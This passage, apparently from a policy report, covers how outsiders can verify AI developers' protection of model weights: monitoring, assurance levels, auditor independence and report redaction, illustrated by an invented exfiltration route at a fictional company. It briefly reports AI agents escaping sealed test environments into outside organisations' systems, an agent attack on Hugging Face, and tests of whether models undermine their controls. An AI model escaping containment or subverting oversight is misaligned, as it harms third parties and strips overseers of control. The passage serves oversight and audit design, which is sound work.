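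The seL4 proofs also leave out timing channels, in which an attacker infers a secret from how long the computer takes to do something. AWS designs its systems to prevent a related family of leaks. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, published by AWS, explains that different customers' machines never share the small, fast memories inside the processor through which such leaks occur. A verifier would have to confirm this separation by inspection.

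A proof's most important limit is that it covers only the property somebody wrote down. Even if every assumption held, the danger may lie elsewhere. Larkfield could prove that no server exceeds its own outbound limit, but the forty servers together would still leak the weights. An isolation proof wouldn't help either, because the thieves' program runs beside the model, inside the boundary the proof protects.

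AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. A computer can recheck the proofs, so an outside expert's time is better spent reviewing the specification and assumptions and judging whether they match the threat.

### Continuous observation

All these methods cover a system only up to a certain date. In continuous observation, the developer gives the verifier a standing feed of settings, alerts and changes, so the verifier learns quickly when a condition of the finding stops holding. At Larkfield, a simple program could have calculated the copying time every hour by dividing the size of the weights by the outbound cap. When the engineers compressed the model in August, the verifier would have known the same day that the copying time had fallen below the required 72 hours.

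Brundage and colleagues call a finding that depends on such a feed "live certification". Companies would tell auditors about planned changes, and if a change mattered, the auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had reviewed it. Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Financial auditors have established thresholds for this, but AI auditors don't have them yet, and they could never finish an audit if they reopened it after every software update.

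A monitor covers only the systems connected to it, and a dishonest company or a skilled intruder may be able to feed it false data. It also can't show that the containment measures were sufficient. If the verifier had monitored each server's limit before finding the gap, the monitor would have shown no problem. People on site can notice things that no one thought to monitor, which is one argument for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. METR and the research group Redwood Research have run a pilot of this at OpenAI, discussed later with the publication disputes of 2026.

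### AI Assurance Levels

Readers need to know how deep an audit went, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At a higher level, the auditor can be more confident in the conclusion, whether or not it favors the company. Each level adds to the access given at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access added | What the auditor can detect | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
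| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, written statements, key staff | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some model internals, sample logs, safety and security documents, staff across departments | Negligence, basic failures of security controls | Problems in systems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
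| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, unannounced site inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

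The price estimates are very rough. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They thought that, if someone paid for the necessary work, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

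The levels cover every major risk a company poses, including theft of the weights. AAL-1 is too shallow for containment, because an auditor who queries Larkfield's model for three weeks and accepts the company's written statements will learn almost nothing about its servers. An AAL-2 auditor might find the gap if the servers were in the sample. AAL-3 is the first level at which the auditor directly verifies all the important parts of a company's information security, and it wasn't available in January 2026.

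Computer security has had professional testers for decades, and Brundage and colleagues note that it gives auditors a much better-established field to draw on than most of AI safety does. A verifier could examine everything that touches the weights in great depth and leave the rest of the company alone. The report would then have to state that narrow scope, because high confidence about the servers that hold one model doesn't extend to the whole company.

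### Access levels for testing models

In the same month, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) published a second scale with a confusingly similar name. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines three Access Levels (ALs), which describe what evaluators receive, whereas an AAL describes how far readers can rely on the result. The스 scale is meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying it.

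At AL1, evaluators can query the model, including a version without safety training, and they get basic information about its training and safeguards. At AL2, they can also retrain the model on their own data, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and learn in detail how the company ran its own tests. At AL3, they can examine and change the model's internal workings and read the company's full test reports. Evaluators get at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. In practice, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's full model access on a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

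The scale covers models much more than company security. It matters to containment because capability tests decide when the requirement applies. If shallow access causes evaluators to miss a dangerous ability, the requirement takes effect too late. But an evaluator could have everything in AL3 without being told about Larkfield's forty servers. The closest item on the list to that kind of information is the company's internal rules on which employees may access what.

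Someone verifying containment may not need access to the model. They need to know who can reach the weights, where the copies are and how fast data can leave, and they can learn all of that without opening the weight files.

The Frontier Model Forum, which gives the industry's view of what access to allow, says effective assessments give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. Assessors may need documents, test results and sometimes controlled use of a model, and must show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. The Forum acknowledges that assessors who want to repeat a company's tests may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedures, which are often difficult to provide. It describes these as approaches that members have "used or considered", so readers can't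 tell which company allows what. Its account doesn't cover broader auditing, and it offers little support for a verifier's request to see Larkfield's server settings.

### Deep access as a security risk

A serious objection from developers is that everyone who can examine the defences is another person whom a thief could hack, bribe or impersonate. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders who know a company's security architecture pose a risk, and add that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry secrets between them. Access to models is also risky, because the probabilities a model gives for its next word can reveal its size and design, and fuller access might let someone reconstruct the weights.

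In containment testing, the verifier's findings may be the most sensitive material. A written account of how to get from a fake login page to a full copy of Larkfield's weights would save a criminal group months of work. If the verifier keeps that account on a laptop, Larkfield's security depends on the security of that laptop. A confidentiality agreement with the verifier would not stop a hacker from stealing the account.

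Developers can protect sensitive information by having verifiers work on site, use monitored company devices, and read documents in a supervised room. They can also give verifiers accounts that expire automatically and record every file they open. Charnock and colleagues conclude that such safeguards, which other industries already use, can probably deal with the risks of giving verifiers access. Brundage and colleagues point to company takeovers, in which a separate "clean team" studies the target's secrets and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. They also note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testers.

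Newer technical methods would let outsiders run tests without seeing the secret material. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The software ran inside secure areas of Nvidia H100 chips, so that neither side could see what the other wanted to protect. The trials involved only small systems that were not in production, so they don't yet show that the method works for a frontier model.

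Ordinary precautions remove much of the risk of giving outsiders access to test containment. Larkfield's verifier can read settings but not change them, so the number of people who may install software on the servers stays at 20. The attack team uses a decoy file. The account of the gap stays on Larkfield's machines until engineers have closed the gap, after which the account is much less useful to a thief. Some risk remains because even a closed route reveals something about how a company builds its systems. But if a company lets no one look, gaps like Larkfield's stay open, and an attacker may find them first.

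The harder disagreement is over who decides what the verifier sees. Security specialists and the Frontier Model Forum favour least privilege, under which people get only the access their task requires. An AAL-3 auditor, by contrast, may examine any system, process or decision. If Larkfield decides what access is necessary, it will probably show the verifier the parts it has already thought about, but the gap is in a part it hasn't considered. One workable compromise is to let verifiers open any setting on any server in Larkfield's offices, but leave with only the text that both sides have checked for secrets.

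A developer may still refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that if it does so without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, and that there should be a fair process for settling disputes. If Larkfield wouldn't show the outbound settings of ten of its servers, the verifier would assume that those ten had no outbound limit, and the measures would fail the requirement.

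## Who verifies, and what makes them independent

A verifier who fails Larkfield for hiding ten servers may not be hired again next year, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. Readers would struggle to notice this leniency, because a finding that containment is sufficient depends heavily on judgement. Readers who can't repeat the test need to know whether the verifier has the right skills, who chose and pays them, and what other business they do with the developer. They also need to know who controls the methods and the report's wording, and whether the developer can drop the verifier after a bad finding.

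### How a result becomes biased

A developer can get a favourable result from honest verifiers by choosing among them. Suppose any competent verifier has a 70% chance of finding the gap in Larkfield's outbound limit. If Larkfield hires one and publishes whatever they find, the chance of a mistaken pass is 30%. If it hires three who work independently and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one missed the gap is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for auditors in this way. Announcing each appointment before the work starts would also help, because outsiders would notice if a report never appeared.

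Payment can bias a result even when every sentence in the report is true. A verifier who depended on Larkfield's fee could agree to test whether each server keeps to its own limit, which it does, and never test the forty servers together. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which incentives like these consistently pushed findings towards what management wanted. It also warns about assessors who rely on repeat contracts with one company, own shares in it or later take a job there. Shares are a particular problem in AI, since some of the people with the right skills have worked for the developers and can't sell their shares for some time.

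The audit fee may matter less than the verifier's other business. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company whose accounts it checked. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Suppose a firm earns $1 million for testing Larkfield's containment and $30 million a year for installing Larkfield's model at banks. It could easily afford to lose the first contract, but not the second. The firm would also want banks to think well of the model, even if Larkfield never pressured it.

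A developer that controls the method can determine the result before the test begins. For example, Larkfield could refuse to give the attack team an engineer's account, and the team might then never reach the servers. Control over the wording lets a developer describe a failure as an "area for improvement". A developer that can cancel the contract at any time has some influence over both the method and the wording, because the verifier will anticipate what the client wants. Larkfield could give up most of that influence by appointing its verifier for three years and paying the whole fee to a neutral party at the start.

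### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to expose flaws, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

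The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But Accenture's interests aren't tied to Anthropic alone, since it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, as described in Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

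Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and conceded that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". With pooled funding, several developers or donors would pay into a common fund, so no single developer could cut off a verifier's income.

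Accenture is a large consulting firm with clients in many industries, so it could survive losing Anthropic, whereas a small evaluator might not survive losing its main client. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI. But Accenture gained much of that knowledge through the kind of business that creates the conflict of interest. That knowledge is also more useful for assessing deployment measures than for working out how a criminal group would use an engineer's password to reach the model weights.

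### The evaluators' open letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed an open letter published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) supports embedded evaluation and sets conditions for it. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, pay them according to what they find, or "have other significant commercial business with them".

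The letter doesn't mention Accenture, but it is hard to see how Accenture could meet the last condition while the joint business group exists. The signatories also ask for:

- more than one evaluator at each company, with freedom to publicise disagreements;
- direct access to the company's board;
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits;
- funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Some signatories have an interest in a strict rule on commercial ties, although they signed in a personal capacity. They include staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which now assess models for Anthropic or OpenAI, and such a rule would exclude a much larger competitor. Their case against commercial ties is still strong because it rests on the experience of financial auditing.

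When NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* raised the conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address it. Four weeks after the letter, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This test is weaker than the letter's condition because a firm can do a great deal of business with a client without depending on it. Accenture could arguably pass the test without meeting the letter's condition.

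### Verifiers who take little or no money

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Since October, six of its staff have worked inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as an employee. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

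METR disclosed in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. That free use is a non-cash form of compensation. METR also rents space in a research centre that hosts staff of AI developers, and some of the people who worked on the report have close personal relationships with such staff, according to NPR. METR has since adopted a policy of weighing possible bias against the skills a project needs.

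METR has a team embedded at Anthropic, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see that team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets well, but it does less to make METR independent, because METR as a whole still wants Anthropic's cooperation.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, has published detailed rules for its own conduct. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and states in each public report which applies. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it chooses its own methods. To guard against developers training a model to pass its tests, SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely private and compares the model's results on that set with its results on the other tasks. If the model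 does much better on the other tasks, it might have been trained on them.

SecureBio does not always get the terms its own rules call for. It agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. According to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed all this so that readers could take it into account. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has put SecureBio in the lowest of its three evaluator tiers, where evaluators have narrow assignments and need approval to publish. Readers should therefore compare a verifier's published principles with the terms of each engagement.

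Government institutes have no consulting business to protect. In 2024 the American and British AI Safety Institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published the unwelcome finding that testers who used jailbreaks got "answers that should have been prevented". FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* notes that the American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company could presumably decline the next test, and a new government could give the institute other priorities.

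| Arrangement | Who pays | Other ties | Main pressure on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Joint business group, heavy use of Claude Code | Losing fees and other business |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Free computing, shared premises, personal relationships | Losing access |
| SecureBio | Some developers cover costs | SecureBio discloses them in each report | Too little time, losing access |
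| US and UK institutes in 2024 | Taxpayers | Voluntary testing agreements | Losing access, changes of government |

Even when a developer doesn't pay its verifier, it still controls the verifier's access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He thinks this would change only if the law required companies to accept evaluations of a set depth.

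### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next. The Indian Express' *OpenAI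 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes all three accounts.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter to its board and safety committees, but did not say what else it involved. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had earlier cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

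Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the three passed on and what the rules allowed. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. Whoever is right, the dismissals can make other staff less willing to talk to verifiers. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If Larkfield had just fired its contact with the verifier and given no clear reason, the night-shift engineer would probably say very little in an interview. Written rules on what staff may tell a verifier, agreed before the work starts, would protect both the engineer and the company's secrets.

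### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and the protocols for their work cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Each has a separate assignment:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
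- **Goodfire** analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended.

Some of these assessors have ties that readers should know about. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI included testing the company's methods for preventing models from scheming. That experience makes Apollo's staff better qualified, but they may be judging methods they helped to improve. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly declined. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer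 has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

OpenAI also selects the employees that Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Korbak called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

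The four assignments cover how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. As announced, none includes checking whether someone, such as a criminal group, could steal model weights, though a reader could easily take "four independent assessors" as assurance about security in general. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary job.

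### Competence and the verifier's own test environment

An independent verifier can still be wrong, or cause harm during a test. Claude models reached the internet from cybersecurity test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR is investigating, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Models from Meta and Google also reached outside companies, during tests that the developers ran with the firm Irregular.

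These were failures to contain agents rather than weights, but they matter for any verifier who uses AI agents in an attack exercise. Verifiers may have to use agents if real attackers do. An escape doesn't by itself show who made the mistake. The testing firm may have misconfigured the network, the developer may have supplied a faulty environment, or each may have assumed the other had checked it. A contract for such a test should therefore name one party to build the environment and another to check it.

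The check can be fairly simple. Before any model runs, someone who did not build the environment should try to get out of it by every route an agent might use, including web requests, address lookups and the tools that download software. The testers should own the addresses of the test's targets, so that an agent that gets out won't treat a real company as part of the exercise. During the test, someone with the authority to stop it should watch the outbound traffic. The verifier's report can then state who did these checks and when.

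Skill in one field doesn't carry over to another. SecureBio's biologists may be excellent judges of whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold but not know how to find an unprotected copy of its weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations that lack some of the necessary expertise form consortia or hire subcontractors. Larkfield could use one team to establish when the containment requirement applies and another to test whether the measures meet it.

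### Too few evaluators

The sector consists of "a few dozens" of organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. Teams are also small, with six people from METR inside Anthropic and six from Apollo at OpenAI. Dave Kasten of the evaluation group Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

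Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In his experience, small teams find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but leave the rest unexamined. Six people could probably handle a narrow assignment, though, such as checking how one model's weights are protected.

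Strict rules on independence worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, points out that people with enough expertise have usually crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. These periods would temporarily keep some of the best-qualified people from work where they are urgently needed. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, which could withdraw accreditation for poor work.

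It is easier to find people who are both skilled and independent for verifying containment than for most other questions about AI. Few people outside the developers and their circle know how to test whether a model hides its intentions, but thousands of security professionals know how to break into a company's servers, and most have never worked for an AI developer. They would need to learn how developers store and run model weights, but a verifier could pair them with one or two specialists and disclose those specialists' ties to developers.

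## How a report can be redacted and still inform

Larkfield shouldn't publish its verifier's full report because thieves could use it. But if Larkfield published only a sentence saying that it had passed, outsiders would learn little. A useful public version leaves out the harmful details but keeps what readers need to judge the result.

### Grounds for redaction

There are four good reasons to redact part of a containment report.

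The first reason to redact a passage is that it would help attackers. At Larkfield, this covers the route to the weights, the servers' settings and the hours at which staff review traffic. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that publishing everything about a misuse test would give the public a step-by-step playbook. It recommends describing the withheld material in general terms, so that readers can still interpret the results. This reason weakens at Larkfield once engineers have closed the route, so a redaction made for this reason should have an end date.

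The second reason for redaction is to protect trade secrets, and it is the easiest to apply too broadly. SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, withholds protected intellectual property and hazardous information. It decides what is hazardous by using a reference list or consulting academics, civil society and governments, so the decision isn't left to the developer. Developers' contracts can be much broader. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. In one, "confidential information" covers anything the assessor learns about OpenAI through the work, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. That definition may be reasonable for preventing leaks, but if it also governed redaction, a developer could remove any sentence from the report, including the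 verdict. The contract therefore needs a separate, much shorter list of grounds for redaction.

Personal data is the third reason. Readers don't need the name of the engineer who misunderstood the outbound limit, and in a small team a job title can identify someone just as well. The fourth is a legal restriction, for example on threat information that a government agency gave Larkfield in confidence. A later section compares the grounds for redaction in some laws and in Anthropic's own policy.

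Embarrassment to the developer is not one of the listed reasons for redaction. A failed requirement, a missed deadline or a refusal to show ten servers may hurt a developer's reputation or sales, but readers need these facts most. SecureBio does not let developers redact its results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

Many findings would both embarrass the developer and help attackers. A criminal group that learns Larkfield's measures fail the requirement might decide that an attempt is worth the money, even if the report doesn't show where the gap is. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes later. A verifier can do the same if the delay has a fixed limit, such as 45 days. Without a limit, a developer could keep a failure secret for as long as it left the gap open.

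Readers can combine facts that are harmless by themselves, so checking each sentence separately isn't enough. Suppose Larkfield's public version says that the servers can together send out four megabytes per second and that copying the weights would take 139 hours. Multiplying these figures gives the size of the weights, about two terabytes. If each of the model's parameters takes up two bytes, which is common, the model has about a trillion parameters, and a competitor has learned a trade secret. Leaving out either figure would prevent this. Instead of giving the 139 hours, the public version could say only that copying would take several times longer than the interval between traffic reviews.

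### What the public version has to keep

Several organisations have published lists of what an evaluation report should disclose. The Canadian list includes the purpose of the test, the methods, the system tested, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds the resources available to the testers and their checks on the results. Both lists are mainly about testing models. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal covers whole companies, also want the report to state its level of assurance, anything the auditor excluded and why, and any reservations about the conclusion. A containment report needs all of this and a few more items, because its subject is a developer's promise about its own security.

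| What the public version keeps | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact requirement, with the Framework's version and date | Taking a pass against a weak or outdated requirement for strong security |
| The scope, including what the verifier left out | Assuming that a check of one model's servers covered every copy |
| The dates of the tests | Missing a period when a dangerous model had no proven protection |
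| The access that the developer gave and refused | Reading "no problems found" as covering systems the verifier never saw |
| The methods in outline, with the attackers' budget, time and starting access | Giving a review of documents the weight of a six-month attack |
| The verdict, and how confident the verifier is | Having to guess the result from the tone |
| The number and severity of unresolved problems | Assuming that a pass means nothing is wrong |
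| Whether the verifier tested the repairs | Taking a promised repair for a working one |
| Conflicts of interest, including who paid | Missing a reason for leniency |
| A note on what is missing and why | Believing that the public version is complete |

Little of this would help a thief. The Framework is already public, and knowing the dates of past tests doesn't make it easier to break in. The test attackers' agreed budget is more sensitive, because a group with $5 million would learn that Larkfield had tested its defences only against a group with $1 million. But readers can't tell what a pass means without knowing how strong the test attackers were, and uncertainty about a test probably won't deter a group that can spend $5 million.

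The public version should also mention that the verdict has conditions, that it can lapse, and where the verifier will announce a lapse. Larkfield's verifier set three conditions, and readers don't need the exact figures in them. When Larkfield compressed its model in August, the finding no longer held, and anyone still relying on the report needed to know that.

American freedom-of-information practice offers a simple model for the note on removals. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, released part of one set of records, it attached a form listing possible grounds for withholding the rest, including classified information, reactor security, proprietary information and draft documents. A containment report should also link each removal to a numbered finding, so that readers can see whether the missing text concerns a minor detail or the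 main conclusion. It shouldn't treat drafts as secret by default, because if the verifier's draft called a problem critical and the final report calls it minor, the reason for the change matters.

### From draft to release

Most of the important decisions about redaction come before anyone knows the result. Larkfield's contract with its verifier could set out this procedure:

1. **Agreement.** The contract lists the permitted grounds, the deadlines and the person who will settle disputes.
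2. **Draft.** The verifier writes the full report and a proposed public version together, and records the verdict before Larkfield sees either.
3. **Review.** Larkfield has ten working days to send two separate lists, one of factual errors and one of passages it wants removed. For each passage, it names the ground, explains the harm and proposes replacement wording.
4. **Decision.** The verifier accepts or rejects each request in writing. Larkfield can add a response to the report, but can't change the verdict.
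5. **Dispute.** If they still disagree, an arbitrator who has read the full report decides within five working days.
6. **Release.** The verifier publishes the public version with a signed statement on whether the removals affect the conclusion.
7. **Follow-up.** The verifier corrects errors, announces when a finding lapses, and restores passages when the reason for removing them ends.

The review step uses separate lists for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which developers often combine. OpenAI, for example, reviews and approves assessors' publications for both. A company's staff are well placed to notice factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct them. But a company can also call a judgement inaccurate because it is unwelcome. If Larkfield's engineers say there are 41 servers, not 40, the verifier can count them. But an objection that the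 word "critical" is inaccurate disputes the verifier's opinion, and belongs in a response from Larkfield that readers can see.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over redaction, or a standard-setting body once one exists, without delaying the audit much. The arbitrator has to understand computer security, since someone who doesn't will find it hard to reject any claim that a passage would help attackers. The contract should also say what happens if the arbitrator misses the deadline. One sensible default is to publish on time with the disputed passages removed and marked as disputed. That protects the secret, if there is one, without giving Larkfield a reason to delay. The default shouldn't apply to the verdict or anything else in the table, or Larkfield could get them removed by disputing them.

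Developers had kept much more control than this in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the terms at eight of them. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review and possible redaction. OpenAI did the same for tests before a model's release, and it had the final say over the content of its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Google DeepMind's staff wrote up external testers' results internally and didn't name the testers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported simply that evaluators could publish without its approval once a model was out. OpenAI allowed this if the evaluators had tested the released model on their own. That freedom helps little with containment, because nobody can test a company's servers from outside without its permission. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025)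 included the option of answering that a company had committed in advance to publishing an independent report without redactions, but the institute's comparison records no company that had done so.

The verifier's closing statement may be a reader's only way to judge whether to rely on the rest of the report, so it should be written with care. SecureBio states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. A redaction can remove the evidence for a verdict but leave the verdict intact, as when Larkfield's verifier omits the route to the weights. The verifier can still sign in that case, after saying which evidence is missing. If a redaction would leave readers with a false belief about the verdict itself, the verifier should refuse to sign and should have a contractual right to say so publicly. Where the company writes the summary, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to attest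 that it is fair. SecureBio prefers to publish its own report or statement next to the company's, to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

Some redactions become unnecessary over time. In one of OpenAI's excerpts, most confidentiality duties end two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. The timing for a containment report could depend on repairs instead of a fixed period. Larkfield's verifier, for example, might publish the general nature of the gap once other developers had had time to look for the same mistake in their own systems.

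### Release in tiers

Readers need different amounts of detail, and Brundage and colleagues sort them roughly by what they can do about a problem. The board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators get the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public gets a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions.

Larkfield's board has to decide whether training continues, so it needs the verdict in the verifier's own words. If only the head of security briefs the directors, they will hear about the failure from the person responsible for it. The directors don't need to keep a copy of the attack steps, so they could read the technical annex in a supervised room and keep the rest of the report.

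A regulator can compare the full report with the public version. The verifier can make this easy by giving each finding the same number in every tier. If the public version has findings 1, 2 and 4, everyone can see that finding 3 is missing, and the regulator can look it up. The verdict and the severity of each finding should also be the same in every tier. A version for a less trusted audience can leave out details, but it would mislead that audience if it contradicted the full report.

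Almost everyone a stolen model might harm is in the public tier. They can't sign a confidentiality agreement or threaten to take their business elsewhere, so they depend most on the verifier to defend their version of the report.

### One finding in three versions

The following finding comes from the invented full report on Larkfield. It contains something from each of the four grounds for redaction.

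> **Finding 3: outbound limit.** The limit did not meet the requirement on 24 April, and the severity was critical. The limit of 1 MB per second applied to each of the 40 servers separately. An attacker with the password of any of the 20 people listed in Annex B could install a program on all 40, read the decrypted weights and send out the full 2 TB in 13.9 hours. Staff review traffic at 09:00 each day, so a theft that started at 09:30 would end about ten hours before the next review. J. Marsh, who runs the server team, believed that the limit covered all the servers together. A government agency has told Larkfield in confidence that a criminal group is preparing fake login pages for its staff. Larkfield has since capped the combined traffic at 4 MB per second. In a retest on 12 May, the limit met the requirement for all routes examined.

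A good public version of the same finding would be:

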